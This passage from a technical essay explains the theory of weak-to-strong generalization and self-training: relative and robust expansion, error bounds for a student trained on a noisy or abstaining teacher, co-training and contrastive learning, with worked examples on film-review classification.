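This is relative expansion, and its values are on a different scale from those in self-training. Suppose A has 80 inputs and B has 20. A set of 10 inputs in B with 20 neighbours in A makes up 50% of B, and its neighbours make up 25% of A. The ratio is 0.5, even though the set has twice as many neighbours as members. A value below 1 therefore doesn't mean that a set has fewer neighbours than members. If B itself is one of the sets that must expand, c cannot exceed 1, because B's neighbours make up at most 100% of A.

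Working with shares also removes the need for an upper limit on set size. Wei and colleagues required expansion only of sets smaller than a, because a set that fills half its class can't triple. Under relative expansion, all of B satisfies the condition with c = 0.5 if its neighbours make up half of A. The condition instead exempts small sets, those that make up at most a share q of B, so that a few isolated inputs don't violate the assumption. Wei and colleagues had already made the same exemption in their additive condition.

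Each theorem about correcting the teacher's errors requires expansion only of the sets larger than q in one of two families. The first family contains, for each classifier that the student could become, the set of inputs in B on which it is wrong and consistent, meaning that it gives all their neighbours the same label as the input itself. The second contains the sets on which a classifier is right and consistent. For example, someone could pick out reviews by hand so that none of their paraphrases were in A. A theorem that uses the second family would not require this set to expand if no possible student were right and consistent on exactly those reviews.

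Balcan and colleagues had used the same idea for clustered data, where many sets are irrelevant if the learner never splits a cluster. Here the idea is part of the definition, so c depends on both the data and the student. Allowing more classifiers adds sets to the family, which can lower c but never raise it.

### From copied errors to correct answers

The last change is the direction of expansion. Suppose again that the teacher mislabels 20 inputs in a group of 100, and that the student is consistent everywhere.

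In self-training, the argument starts from the errors that the student copies. A consistent student extends them to their neighbours in the correct region, where it then disagrees with the teacher. Copying 10 errors saves the student 10 disagreements, so it is a bad bargain only if the errors have more than 10 neighbours in the correct region. Ten inputs are 50% of the wrong region and 12.5% of the correct one, so the relative expansion has to be above 0.25. For a general error rate, the requirement is

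c > α/(1 − α)

To convert an expansion factor from self-training into relative expansion, subtract 1 for the set itself and multiply by α/(1 − α). This assumes that all the new neighbours lie in the correct region. With α = 0.2, the multiplier is 0.25:

| Expansion factor in self-training | Correctly labelled neighbours of 10 copied errors | Relative expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 of 80 | 0.25 |
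| 3 | 20 of 80 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 40 of 80 | 1 |

The threshold of 0.25 corresponds to a factor of 2, the same factor above which a perfectly consistent student could not repeat any error in the original example with 100 inputs.

Lang and colleagues instead start with the inputs that the teacher labelled correctly and the student also gets right. Suppose the student is right on 40 of the 80 inputs in the correct region. Their neighbours in the wrong region have the same true label, and a consistent student gives them that label too, correcting the teacher's error on each one. The 40 inputs are 50% of the correct region, so with c = 0.5 their neighbours must make up at least 25% of the wrong region, which is 5 inputs.

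The theorem applies whenever c is above 0, even if a set of 40 has only five neighbours and so hardly expands in the everyday sense. The argument doesn't have to compare what the student loses by copying labels with what it gains. For any such c, a student that is right on much of the correct region must also be right on some of the wrong region, although a small c guarantees only a few corrections.

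Both directions use the same links between the two regions, but they can give very different values of c. Suppose 3 of the 20 mislabelled inputs have no neighbours in the correct region. In the older direction, these three form a set that doesn't expand, so q has to be at least 15% for the assumption to hold. In the newer direction, the correct region can still have the other 17 as neighbours, so c can be as high as 0.85 without this increase in q. The condition still holds, though the three isolated inputs may remain errors.

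### How closely the student has to fit

Lang and colleagues restate the older result in their own terms, as Theorem C.2, to compare the two. Let D be the share of the group on which the student disagrees with the teacher, and ρ the share on which it is inconsistent. Let k = c(1 − α)/α, which is the number of correctly labelled neighbours per copied error that expansion guarantees. If k is above 1, and the student disagrees with the teacher or is inconsistent on at most a share α · (1 + q(k − 1)) of the group, then

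student's error ≤ 2qα + 2ρ + D − α

With α = 0.2, c = 0.5 and q = 0.1, k is 2 and the error guarantee holds only if the student disagrees with the teacher on no more than 22% of inputs. A consistent student that disagrees on 20% has an error of at most 4%.

When q is 0, as in co-training with independent views, the limit is exactly α. No student can disagree with the teacher on less than α in that setting, so the theorem covers only the student that minimises the disagreement exactly, and this student is right everywhere. A finite sample generally can't guarantee that training finds this student. The newer theorem allows disagreement or inconsistency on up to 1 − q − α of the group, which is 70% in the example.

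In the film reviews, the older requirement fails for one of the two classes. The rule mislabels 33% of the positive reviews it covers, so the older requirement is a relative expansion above 0.49, and Lang and colleagues measured 0.32. The newer direction requires only a value above 0, and they measured 0.50. The rule mislabels 11% of the negative reviews it covers, so the older requirement is a value above 0.12, and they measured 0.17. These measurements depend on using paraphrases as neighbours, and another kind of neighbour might meet the older requirement for both classes.

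### The two bounds

The main result on correction is Theorem 4.1. It assumes that sets of correctly labelled inputs on which a possible student is right and consistent expand into the wrong region with factor c. The student must also disagree with the teacher or be inconsistent on at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the group, and q must be small enough that this limit is no higher than 1 − q − α. Then

student's error ≤ D + α · (1 − 3c/2) + 2α/(1 − 2α) · ρ

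Without assuming expansion, the student's error is at most D + α, because the student can be wrong only where it disagrees with the teacher or the teacher is wrong. Expansion reduces the α in this sum. The factor 3/2 comes from the limit on the student's fit. This limit ensures that a consistent student is right on at least three quarters of the correct region, so by expansion it corrects at least 3c/4 of the teacher's errors. Each correction counts twice because it is both an error that the student doesn't repeat and a disagreement that isn't a new error.

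Theorem B.1 replaces the three quarters with the student's actual accuracy and is therefore tighter. It needs only the looser limit of 1 − q − α. Let

c′ = c/(1 − α + cα)

Then

student's error ≤ [D − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αρ] / (1 − 2c′α)

Both theorems hold for any student that meets the conditions, regardless of how it was trained. The number c appears in the bound but not in a training objective, so the student can be trained without knowing c. If c = 1 and the student is consistent, c′ is also 1 and the bound becomes (D − α)/(1 − 2α), which is Blum and Mitchell's formula for independent views.

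### The proof of the tighter bound

Let e be the student's error, v the share of correctly labelled inputs on which the student is both right and consistent, and u the share of wrongly labelled inputs on which it is right.

The proof begins by checking that the set behind v is large enough for the expansion assumption to cover it. A correctly labelled input can be missing from this set only if the student disagrees with the teacher there or is inconsistent. Such inputs make up at most 1 − q − α of the group, and so at most (1 − q − α)/(1 − α) of the correct region. This leaves

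v ≥ q/(1 − α)

which is above q whenever q is positive. If q is 0, the set could be empty, but then the next inequality holds trivially. (The printed proof multiplies by 1 − α at this point where it should divide. The conclusion still holds after the correction.)

By expansion, the neighbours of the set make up at least a share c · v of the wrong region. The student gives each of them the same label as a neighbour on which it is right, and all inputs in the group have the same true label. So it is right on all these neighbours, which the teacher got wrong:

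u ≥ c · v

This is already a guarantee of correction, but it contains v, and v depends on true labels that nobody has. The proof replaces it with the student's overall error. The student is both right and consistent on at least 1 − e − ρ of the group. In the correct region, these inputs account for (1 − α)v of the group, and in the wrong region for at most αu. Since v is at most u/c,

1 − e − ρ ≤ (1 − α) · u/c + αu = u/c′

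and therefore

u ≥ c′ · (1 − e − ρ)

A student that is right and consistent on most of the group must therefore be right on a corresponding share of the inputs the teacher mislabels. The number c′ is c adjusted to compare with the whole group instead of the part the teacher labels correctly.

The last ingredient is the count of disagreements. The student disagrees with the teacher wherever it corrects an error, which is a share αu of the group. It also disagrees wherever it makes a new error in the correct region. The share of new errors is e minus the student's errors in the wrong region, or e − α(1 − u). With more than two labels, both can also be wrong in different ways, which only adds disagreements. So

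D ≥ αu + e − α(1 − u) = e − α + 2αu

Inserting the lower bound for u gives

D ≥ e − α + 2c′α(1 − e − ρ)

Solving for e gives the theorem. Dividing by 1 − 2c′α is valid because α < 1/2, and c′ ≤ 1 when c ≤ 1.

This proof has no symbol for separation, but separation still affects ρ. Expansion counts only neighbours within the group, while consistency covers all neighbours, so reviews with paraphrases of the opposite meaning would raise ρ even for a student that labelled every input correctly.

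### A case worked by hand

For negative reviews, the rule's error rate is α = 0.11 and the relative expansion is c = 0.848, as Lang and colleagues estimated it with a heuristic search. In the worst of five training runs, the SentenceBERT student disagreed with the rule on 12% of these reviews. Suppose it is consistent on all of them. Then

c′ = 0.848/(0.89 + 0.848 × 0.11) = 0.862

and

student's error ≤ [0.12 − 0.11 × (2 × 0.862 − 1)] / (1 − 2 × 0.862 × 0.11) = 0.0403/0.810 = 0.05

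The bound is 5%, less than half the rule's 11%. The student's actual error was 4% in its worst run.

For example, suppose the rule mislabels 1,100 of 10,000 reviews and the student disagrees with the rule on 1,200. In the worst case that expansion allows, the student makes about 298 new errors, so it is right on 96.6% of the 8,900 reviews that the rule labels correctly. Expansion then implies that it is right on at least 82% of the mislabelled reviews, or 902, which together with the 298 new errors accounts for all 1,200 disagreements. The student repeats the rule's other 198 errors, so it is wrong on 496 reviews, about 5%. It could not have made 400 new errors, because it would still have had to correct about 891 old ones, for a total of 1,291 disagreements.

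Theorem 4.1 gives an error bound of 9% for the same numbers, a much smaller improvement on the rule. The older direction does better here if the measured 0.17 holds for all sets above 24% of the wrong region, because Theorem C.2 then narrowly covers this student and limits its error to 6.3%.

Lang and colleagues also left out of the calculation any reviews on which the student was inconsistent. Each 1% of reviews in this group would add about 0.23 percentage points to the bound, compared with 2 points in Theorem C.2. At the same rate of disagreement, the guaranteed improvement would disappear once the group reached about 26% of the reviews.

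For positive reviews, the bound is no help. With α = 0.33, c = 0.497 and a disagreement of 29%, it comes to 37%, which is worse than the rule. The student was in fact wrong on 35% in its worst run. So a c above 0 is enough for the theorem to apply but not for an improvement. For a consistent student, the bound is below the teacher's error only if

D < 2c′α(1 − α)

For a teacher with a 20% error, this gives the following figures:

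| Relative expansion c | Least possible disagreement | Error bound at that disagreement | Error bound at 20% disagreement | Improvement guaranteed if disagreement is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5% | 15% | 32% | 9.4% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 10% | 22.9% | 17.8% |
| 0.75 | 15% | 5% | 12.3% | 25.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 32% |

A consistent student must correct some of the teacher's errors, so it disagrees with the teacher on at least a share cα of inputs. At that minimum, every disagreement is a correction, but any further disagreements could be new errors. A student therefore gets the best guarantee by fitting the pseudolabels as closely as it can while staying consistent. When expansion is weak, the student must come very close to the minimum to have any guarantee of improvement.

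### A student that can copy everything

Suppose the student could become a classifier that reproduces the teacher's label on every labelled input. This copy is right on the whole correct region and wrong on the whole wrong region. If a correctly labelled input has a neighbour in the wrong region, the copy gives the two different labels, so it is inconsistent on that input. The copy is therefore both right and consistent on exactly the correctly labelled inputs that have no neighbour in the wrong region. This set doesn't expand into the wrong region at all.

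If this set takes up more than a share q of the correct region, c is 0 for every student in the class, including those that would have done well. Theorem B.1 then reduces to D + α, the bound that needs no assumptions. For a student that copies the teacher, D is 0 and the bound is the teacher's error, α.

If the set is smaller than that, the copy is inconsistent on most of the correct region. The factor c may then be above 0, and other students in the class can still have a guarantee. But the copy exceeds the limit on disagreement and inconsistency, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Training that only minimises disagreement will choose the copy, because no other student fits the pseudolabels better. The guarantee is therefore useful only if training also favours consistency.

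The bag-of-words classifier trained on the rule's labels did no better than the rule. On the reviews the rule covers, both were right on 89.5% of the negative ones and 67.1% of the positive ones. The SentenceBERT student, whose features stay fixed during training, could not match the rule's labels exactly.

It is less clear what stops the student from copying its teacher exactly when the student is a large language model and training changes all its weights. Burns and colleagues expect that, with unlimited data, a student trained simply to fit the teacher's labels would imitate the teacher perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. The theorem contains no sample size, so limited data can matter only by restricting which classifiers training can reach. Lang and colleagues accept this reading, saying that their assumptions may hold because of the choice of student or the way optimisation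 works. They also note that in earlier experiments students failed to match their teachers exactly even when they had the capacity to.

If the obstacle is the training process, the length of training matters. When Burns and colleagues trained students much larger than their teachers to predict people's preferences, accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen every example once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, though identifying that moment requires true labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives error bounds without using expansion and likewise advises against training the strong model for too long on weak labels. Longer training may allow students to reach classifiers that copy the teacher more closely, so a value of c measured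 on briefly trained students might be too high for students trained longer.

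## Weak-to-strong learning: inputs the teacher left unlabelled

Correcting the film-review rule helps only with the few reviews it labels. Lang and colleagues ran the rule on IMDb, a collection of 50,000 reviews, half of them positive. The rule counts how often "incredible" and "horrible" occur in a review and labels it according to the more frequent word. It abstains when the counts are equal, usually because neither word occurs. It therefore labels only about 8% of the negative reviews and 4% of the positive ones. The student trains only on these reviews but has to classify the rest too.

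A bag-of-words student that relies only on the two words has nothing to go on when neither occurs, so it gives every such review the same label. The student built on SentenceBERT can do better, because a review that calls a film superb gets similar numbers to one that calls it incredible. Lang and colleagues report these accuracies:

| Student | Unlabelled negative reviews | Unlabelled positive reviews | All reviews | All reviews, after training on true labels |
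|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 100% | 0% | 50.1% | 84.9% |
| SentenceBERT | 85.8% | 74.9% | 81.8% | 89.4% |

The bag-of-words student trained on the rule's labels does no better overall than a coin flip. The last column shows that it could have learned far more from better labels.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes such gains to overlap points, which are inputs containing both a pattern the teacher can use and one that only the student can use. For example, a review might call a film "incredible" and also praise the acting. The rule labels the review because it contains "incredible". From that label, the student can learn that praise for the acting suggests a positive review, which helps it classify reviews the rule leaves unlabelled.

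### What an abstention costs in older bounds

The bound by Fu and colleagues counts every unlabelled review as an error. When the rule abstains, their analysis gives each label a probability of one half, so both probabilities are off by one half, which adds up to a full error. For the film reviews, the error bound is therefore above 94%, although guessing would be wrong only half the time. Dasgupta and colleagues count an abstention as a random guess when calculating a rule's total error. By that measure, the two-word rule is right on about 52% of reviews, but this figure doesn't measure the accuracy of a student trained on the rule.

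In Proposition 3.2, Lang and colleagues adapt the self-training theorem of Wei and colleagues by counting each abstention as a teacher error. The theorem allows errors on less than a third of each class, so the teacher has to label more than two thirds of it correctly. If 20% of the teacher's labels in each class are wrong, it has to label more than 83% of the class to reach that threshold.

The film-review rule falls far short of this requirement. If abstentions count as errors, it is wrong on about 93% of the negative reviews. The theorem also needs the set of errors to have a neighbourhood more than three times its size, which is impossible when the set already fills 93% of its class.

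Even with enough coverage, the adapted theorem would give a single bound for labelled and unlabelled inputs together. Lang and colleagues prefer separate bounds because a student can succeed on one kind of input and not the other. Their SentenceBERT student hardly improved on the rule's labels for positive reviews, yet it correctly classified three quarters of the positive reviews that the rule left unlabelled.

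### A bound that uses only correctly labelled neighbours

A group of inputs with one true label, such as all negative reviews, now has three regions: correct, wrong and unlabelled. As before, α is the share of labelled inputs that the teacher mislabels, and D is the share of labelled inputs on which the student disagrees with the teacher. In this section, ρ is the share of the unlabelled region on which the student is inconsistent.

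The review "Watching it was a burden" contains neither of the rule's words. A paraphrase with "horrible" falls in the correct region, and one with "incredible" falls in the wrong region. Suppose 200 unlabelled reviews like this each have four paraphrases in the correct region and one in the wrong region, and no two reviews share a paraphrase. The group then has 1,000 labelled reviews, and the rule mislabels 200 of them, so α is 0.2.

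Theorem B.3 uses only the links to the correct region. It considers the sets of unlabelled inputs on which a possible student is wrong and consistent. If such a set takes up more than a share q of the unlabelled region, its neighbours must take up more than c times that share of the correct region. The theorem then states that

student's error on unlabelled inputs ≤ ρ + max{q, D/(c(1 − α))}

To prove this, let u be the share of the unlabelled region on which the student is wrong but consistent. If u is at most q, the bound holds, because the student's only other errors are on inputs where it is inconsistent, and these make up at most ρ.

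If u is above q, the set expands. Its neighbours take up at least a share cu of the correct region, which is c(1 − α)u of all labelled inputs. As in the original counting argument, the student repeats its mistake on all these neighbours, which the teacher labelled correctly, so each one is a disagreement:

D ≥ c(1 − α)u

Dividing by c(1 − α) gives the limit on u, and adding ρ gives the theorem.

The bound doesn't contain the teacher's coverage, so it can apply to a rule that labels 6% of reviews. It also requires no minimum fit between the student and the labels, although a poor fit makes the bound useless.

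In the example, any set of unlabelled reviews has neighbours that take up an equal share of the correct region, so c is 1 and q can be 0. Suppose a consistent student disagrees with the rule on 260 of the 1,000 labelled reviews. Each unlabelled review it gets wrong causes four disagreements, so it is wrong on at most 65 of the 200, or 32.5%.

### What the mislabelled neighbours add

The student could make those 65 errors only if all 260 disagreements were with correct labels, so that it repeated every one of the teacher's 200 errors. That is impossible in this example, because the student would be right on the other 135 unlabelled reviews, each of which has a mislabelled paraphrase. A consistent student would label those paraphrases correctly too, which adds 135 disagreements.

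Theorem B.3 can't account for these because it has no assumption about the wrong region. Its assumptions would still hold if the 200 mislabelled reviews had no unlabelled neighbours. A consistent student could then copy the rule's errors and be wrong on 65 unlabelled reviews.

Theorem 4.2 rules this out with a second requirement. When a possible student is right and consistent on a set of unlabelled inputs larger than q, that set must expand into the wrong region, also with factor c. The student must also satisfy

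D + ρ < c(1 − q − α)

Then

student's error on unlabelled inputs ≤ (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) · ρ + max{q, (D − cα)/(c(1 − 2α))}

The proof counts two kinds of disagreement. Let v be the share of the unlabelled region on which the student is right and consistent, so that u + v = 1 − ρ. If u and v are both above q, then

D ≥ c(1 − α)u + cαv

The first term comes from errors that spread into the correct region, and the second from correct answers that spread into the wrong region. Replacing v with 1 − ρ − u, solving for u, and adding the inconsistent inputs gives the theorem.

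If u is at most q, the bound holds as before. In the remaining case, v is too small for the second requirement to apply, so the student is wrong on nearly every unlabelled input where it is consistent. It would then disagree with the teacher on so much of the correct region that D + ρ would exceed its limit.

In the example, a wrong answer on an unlabelled review causes four disagreements and a right answer causes one. If the student is wrong on w of the 200 unlabelled reviews, the total is 4w + (200 − w). Setting this equal to 260 gives w = 20, an error of 10% instead of 32.5%. The student is right on the other 180, so it has also corrected 180 of the rule's 200 errors.

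Being close to mislabelled inputs helps because a student that is right everywhere disagrees with the teacher on all the teacher's errors. Theorem 4.2 subtracts cα from D to account for this. Theorem B.3 counts every disagreement as a possible sign of error, so in the example it can guarantee only that a student that is always right has an error of at most 25%.

With a 20% teacher error, a consistent student and q = 0, the two theorems give these bounds:

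| Expansion c | Theorem B.3, 26% disagreement | Theorem 4.2, 26% disagreement | Theorem B.3, 20% disagreement | Theorem 4.2, 20% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.5% | 10% | 25% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 43.3% | 24.4% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 53.3% | 50% | 33.3% |

Theorem 4.2 is somewhat more sensitive to inconsistency than Theorem B.3. At this error rate, each 1% of unlabelled inputs on which the student is inconsistent adds 1.33 percentage points to the bound in Theorem 4.2 and 1 point to the bound in Theorem B.3. (In the worked example for domain adaptation, the source-target bound of Cai and colleagues rose by 48 points.) If the student in the top row were inconsistent on 6% of the unlabelled inputs, the bounds at 26% disagreement would be 38.5% and 18%. When q = 0 and c is the same in both directions, Theorem 4.2 gives the smaller bound whenever the bound from Theorem B.3 is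 below 100%.

### Unequal expansion and deliberate abstention

Unlabelled inputs may expand into the two labelled regions at different rates, as Lang and colleagues found for the film reviews. Their Theorem B.2 allows a factor c₁ into the correct region and c₂ into the wrong one. For a consistent student and q = 0, the bound is

(D − c₂α) / (c₁(1 − α) − c₂α)

With c₁ = 1, c₂ = 0.5 and the same D and α as before, the bound is 22.9%. As c₂ approaches 0, it rises to the 32.5% of Theorem B.3. The denominator must be positive, which means wrong answers must cause more disagreement than right ones. Otherwise, a close fit to the pseudolabels would not be evidence that the student is right.

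For inconsistent students, the printed version of Theorem B.2 simplifies the factor that multiplies ρ, but the simplification is valid only if the smaller of c₁ and c₂ is more than 2α times the larger. The proof gives the factor 1 + c₂α/(c₁(1 − α) − c₂α), which requires only that the denominator be positive.

Coverage doesn't appear in these bounds, so discarding doubtful labels can make sense. In *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (2022), the same three researchers keep an example only if many of its nearest neighbours in a pretrained representation have the same pseudolabel. Training on the smaller set raised accuracy by up to 19 percentage points.

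Theorem 4.2 suggests why discarding labels could help. Suppose c is 1 and a consistent student's disagreement with the teacher exceeds α by 6 percentage points. If discarding labels lowers α from 20% to 10%, the bound falls from 10% to 7.5%. But the student then has fewer examples to learn from, so it may fit the remaining labels less closely.

### Recovering the co-training formula of 1998

With a suitable choice of neighbours, Theorem 4.2 reduces to the formula for co-training with independent views. For example, the teacher might label web pages by their link text, abstaining on some, while the student uses only the page text. Lang and colleagues count two pages as neighbours if they have the same page text, even if their link text differs. The student receives the same input for both pages, so it always gives them the same label, and ρ is 0.

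Independence then determines the expansion factor. Suppose the student is wrong on every faculty page whose text belongs to some set W. The link text alone decides whether a page is in the correct, wrong or unlabelled region, and among faculty pages it is independent of the page text. Pages with a text in W therefore make up the same share of all three regions. If they are 10% of the unlabelled region, their neighbours are 10% of the correct region. The same reasoning applies to the pages that the student gets right and their neighbours in the wrong region. So c is 1 and q is 0, and the theorem becomes

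student's error on unlabelled inputs ≤ (D − α)/(1 − 2α)

This is the same expression that Theorem B.1 gave for labelled inputs. In Blum and Mitchell's analysis, the classifier that supplies the labels never abstains, so the version for unlabelled inputs comes from Lang and colleagues.

The neighbours also differ from those in Blum and Mitchell's graph, which connects two pages if they share either their page text or the text of a link to them. Here, connecting pages by shared link text would break the student's consistency, because two pages reached through "my advisor" links can have quite different texts, and the student may label them differently.

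### Why the 2004 condition is not a special case

The construction shows that independent views satisfy the newer assumptions with c = 1, q = 0 and ρ = 0. The theorems still apply when the views are dependent, when some small sets fail to expand and when the student is sometimes inconsistent.

Lang and colleagues call their assumption similar to the left-right expansion of Balcan and colleagues, but they don't derive the 2004 condition or its theorem from their own. Wei and colleagues had made a comparable remark about self-training, calling their assumption and the 2004 one "conceptually equivalent" if one treats neighbouring examples as two views. This analogy between the conditions doesn't show that one theorem follows from the other.

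The ring of six faculty pages from the co-training section shows the difference. It has three page texts and three link texts, and each text occurs with two of the other kind. Suppose the teacher labels only the two pages with a particular link text. These pages have different page texts, and each page text also occurs on one unlabelled page, so two of the four unlabelled pages have a labelled neighbour. The other two share the third page text and have no labelled neighbour. They are half of the unlabelled region, so q must be at least 50%, and neither Theorem B.3 nor Theorem 4.2 can guarantee an error below 50%.

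Yet the ring satisfies the 2004 condition, and co-training labels all of it in two rounds. The 2004 condition only has to ensure that labels keep spreading from round to round. But Lang and colleagues bound the error of a student trained once, so nearly all the unlabelled inputs need labelled neighbours from the start.

The 2004 theorem assumes that confident labels are never wrong, so it has no wrong region and no counterpart to the second requirement of Theorem 4.2.

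## Robust expansion: weighing connections instead of counting neighbours

The expansion theorems for deep networks have so far treated an input as inconsistent if the student labels even one of its neighbours differently. Suppose every input has 50 equally likely neighbours, and the student gives 49 of them the same label as the input. The student's labels agree across 98% of connections, but every input counts as inconsistent, so the theorems guarantee nothing. Training against adversarial changes would bring a student closer to meeting this standard, but Lang and colleagues point out that students improve on their teachers without such training.

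We can't ignore even a few of the student's disagreements with itself, because a set may have a large neighbourhood only through a few improbable connections. If those are the connections where the student disagrees, errors in the set hardly spread. The proof therefore has to weigh connections by their probability, as the co-training proof did.

### The weighted graph of contrastive learning

*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced such weights to explain contrastive learning. This method uses unlabelled images to train a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. Training aims to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to copies of two random images. A linear classifier trained on some labelled images can then predict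 an image's class from its features.

The points of their graph are all the altered copies that could occur. The weight of the connection between two copies is the probability of getting that pair by drawing a random image and altering it twice. The connection between a crop of a dog and a crop of a cat has a weight of almost zero, because hardly any image could produce both. As in the self-training theory, the graph covers the whole population, not just a training sample.

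HaoChen and colleagues assume that this graph has at most m clusters, in the sense that any division of it into m + 1 parts includes at least one part with a conductance of φ or more. A part's conductance is the share of its connection weight that leads out of it. They also assume that one can predict an image's class from an altered copy with an error of at most δ. If the network has more than 2m features and minimises their version of the contrastive objective, some linear classifier on these features has an error of at most order δ/φ², ignoring logarithms, so halving φ quadruples the bound. A class can consist of several disconnected clusters, such as cars and boats, because the network learns its features before anyone decides which clusters belong together.

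HaoChen and colleagues call their assumption closely related to Balcan and colleagues' expansion condition, which also weighted connections by how often they occur. The contrastive objective averages over pairs, so a very rare connection has almost no effect on it. Such training should therefore make a network consistent on most connections but not all. Lang and colleagues' SentenceBERT student uses features from contrastive training.

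### Connections between domains

Weights also matter when a classifier has to move from a labelled source to an unlabelled target. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, explain this with four images: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photo and a butterfly photo. Only the sketches have labels. For example, each image might have a connection of weight 10 to itself, while the connection between two images might have a weight of 3 if they differ only in class, 2 if they differ only in domain and 1 if they differ in both.

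Contrastive learning finds the patterns that best reproduce these weights, which are the leading eigenvectors of the table of weights. There are four candidates. The strength of each is a sum in which a weight counts as positive if the pattern puts the two images on the same side and negative if it separates them:

| Pattern | Strength | Strength if images differing in both have weight 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
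| All four images together | 16 | 17.5 |
| Sketches against photos | 10 | 8.5 |
| Clocks against butterflies | 8 | 6.5 |
| Clock sketch and butterfly photo against the other two | 6 | 7.5 |

A network with three features keeps only the three strongest patterns. With the original weights, it drops the last pattern, so a classifier trained on the sketches has to use the difference between clocks and butterflies, which also works on the photos. With the changed weight, the network drops the difference between clocks and butterflies instead. The classifier can then separate the two sketches only by the last pattern, which gives both photos the wrong label.

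Transfer therefore works if images that differ in both class and domain have weaker connections than images that differ in only one. Shen and colleagues prove a version of this for many classes in a random graph, where the chance of a connection depends only on whether the class and the domain match. The source and target domains can remain easy to tell apart in the features, which distribution matching is meant to prevent.

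Shen and colleagues estimated these connections on real images by training classifiers to tell two groups of altered images apart, taking a high error rate as a sign of strong connections. On DomainNet, which shows the same 40 classes of object in four styles, or domains, the average error was 32.9% for groups differing only in class, 27.4% for groups differing only in domain and 25.1% for groups differing in both. The condition holds, even though different objects in one style are more strongly connected than the same object in two styles.

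The ratios between these estimates also predicted how well contrastive learning transferred between 12 pairs of domains. A formula with two fitted exponents explained 78% of the variation in target accuracy, measured relative to the worst source for each target. For other training methods it explained 21% on average. Twelve pairs is a small sample for this fit, but a separate experiment supports the result. Shen and colleagues trained networks only on images whose domain was easy to recognise, which probably contribute least to connections between domains. Target accuracy was consistently lower than with random subsets of the same size.

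*Beyond Separability* proves that labels transfer without assuming a random graph. Each target image must have at least 8 times as much connection weight to source images of its own class as to those of any other class. The paper calls this relative expansion, although it compares weights rather than shares of two regions. The share of the target image's weight that goes to source images of its own class must also be at least 8 times the square of the largest share that leaves any cluster. If at most 1% leaves any cluster, a share of 0.08% meets this second condition, but the error bound becomes small only when the share is well above that minimum.

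Connections between classes within one domain may be stronger than this, as they apparently are on DomainNet. The theorem therefore avoids the requirement that the paper criticises in Cai and colleagues' theory.

The proof follows a random walk along the connections. A walk that starts from a target dog is more likely to arrive at source dogs than at source cats, but after too many steps the difference disappears. The paper uses this idea to build a classifier that averages the features of each source class and gives more weight to the directions in which features vary most. On ENTITY-30, it classified 65.1% of target images correctly, compared with 46.4% for an ordinary linear classifier on the same features.

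### The robust neighbourhood

Lang and colleagues apply the idea of weighted connections to a student with a teacher. The points of their graph are the inputs themselves, and two inputs have a connection if they are neighbours. Its weight is

w(x, x′) = P(x) · P(x′)

so a connection is weak here if it leads to an improbable input. In the graph of HaoChen and colleagues, by contrast, two common images can have a weak connection because few alterations lead to both.

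Write w(V, U) for the total weight of the connections between two sets V and U. The η-robust neighbourhood of U in a region A is the smallest share of A that one can keep while ignoring at most a fraction η of U's connection weight:

P₁₋η(U, A) = the minimum of P(V | A) over all sets V with w(V, U) ≥ (1 − η) · w(N(U), U)

The sets in a region B satisfy (c, q, η)-robust expansion into A if every set U that the condition covers, with P(U | B) > q, has

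P₁₋η(U, A) > c · P(U | B)

With η = 0, one may ignore nothing, and this is relative expansion as before.

Suppose a teacher correctly labels 1,000 negative film reviews and leaves another 950 unlabelled, and all 1,950 are equally likely. Each unlabelled review has exactly 20 neighbours, all of them paraphrases among the labelled reviews. Nineteen come from a pool of 50 stock reviews, each of which is a paraphrase of 361 unlabelled reviews. The twentieth is a neighbour of no other unlabelled review. Together, the unlabelled reviews have all 1,000 labelled reviews as neighbours, but the 50 stock reviews carry 95% of the connection weight (18,050 of 19,000 connections).

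A student could be wrong on all 950 unlabelled reviews and the 50 stock reviews, and right on the other 950 labelled ones. For each unlabelled review, it would give a different label to only one neighbour in 20. It would also disagree with the teacher on only 5% of the labelled reviews. Plain expansion has a ratio of 1 for the set of unlabelled reviews, which doesn't reveal this possible failure. With η = 0.05, the robust neighbourhood contains only the 50 stock reviews, so the ratio drops to 0.05.

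The idea comes from the study of random walks and graph partitioning. If we add a connection of negligible weight between every two points of a graph, every set has the whole graph as its neighbourhood, but a random walker moves almost exactly as before. Kwok, Lau and Lee (2015), in *Improved Cheeger's Inequality and Analysis of Local Graph Partitioning using Vertex Expansion and Expansion Profile*, avoid ordinary vertex expansion for this reason. Following a 2006 paper by Kannan, Lovász and Montenegro, they count only the points in the smallest outside set that receives at least half of the weight leaving the original set. The 2006 paper used this measure to bound how long a random walk takes to reach a distribution that depends little on its starting point.

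Kwok and colleagues use robust vertex expansion to improve Cheeger's inequality, which says that a graph with edge expansion φ has a spectral gap of at least φ²/2. The spectral gap is computed from the weights and is small if a thin cut nearly splits the graph. Their lower bound is a constant times the product of φ and the robust vertex expansion. If φ is 0.01 but the outgoing connections spread over many points, so that the robust vertex expansion is about 1, Cheeger's bound is 0.00005 and theirs is of order 0.01. Lang and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper on partitioning graphs with buffers, which their co-author Vijayaraghavan wrote with Makarychev and others.

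### Why average consistency is enough

For an input x, let r(x) be the probability that the student gives a random neighbour of x a different label from the one it gives x. The student is η-consistent at x if r(x) is at most η, which Lang and colleagues call η-robust. The old standard is the case η = 0.

Their Lemma B.2 concerns a set U on which the student is η-consistent everywhere. Take one member x′ of U. The neighbours of x′ have a total probability of P(N(x′)), so its connections have a total weight of P(x′) · P(N(x′)). The connections on which the student disagrees with itself make up a share r(x′) of this weight, which is at most η. Adding up over all members of U, the disagreeing connections carry at most a fraction η of the total. The neighbours that U reaches through agreeing connections, written Ñ(U), therefore carry at least the rest:

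w(Ñ(U), U) ≥ (1 − η) · w(N(U), U)

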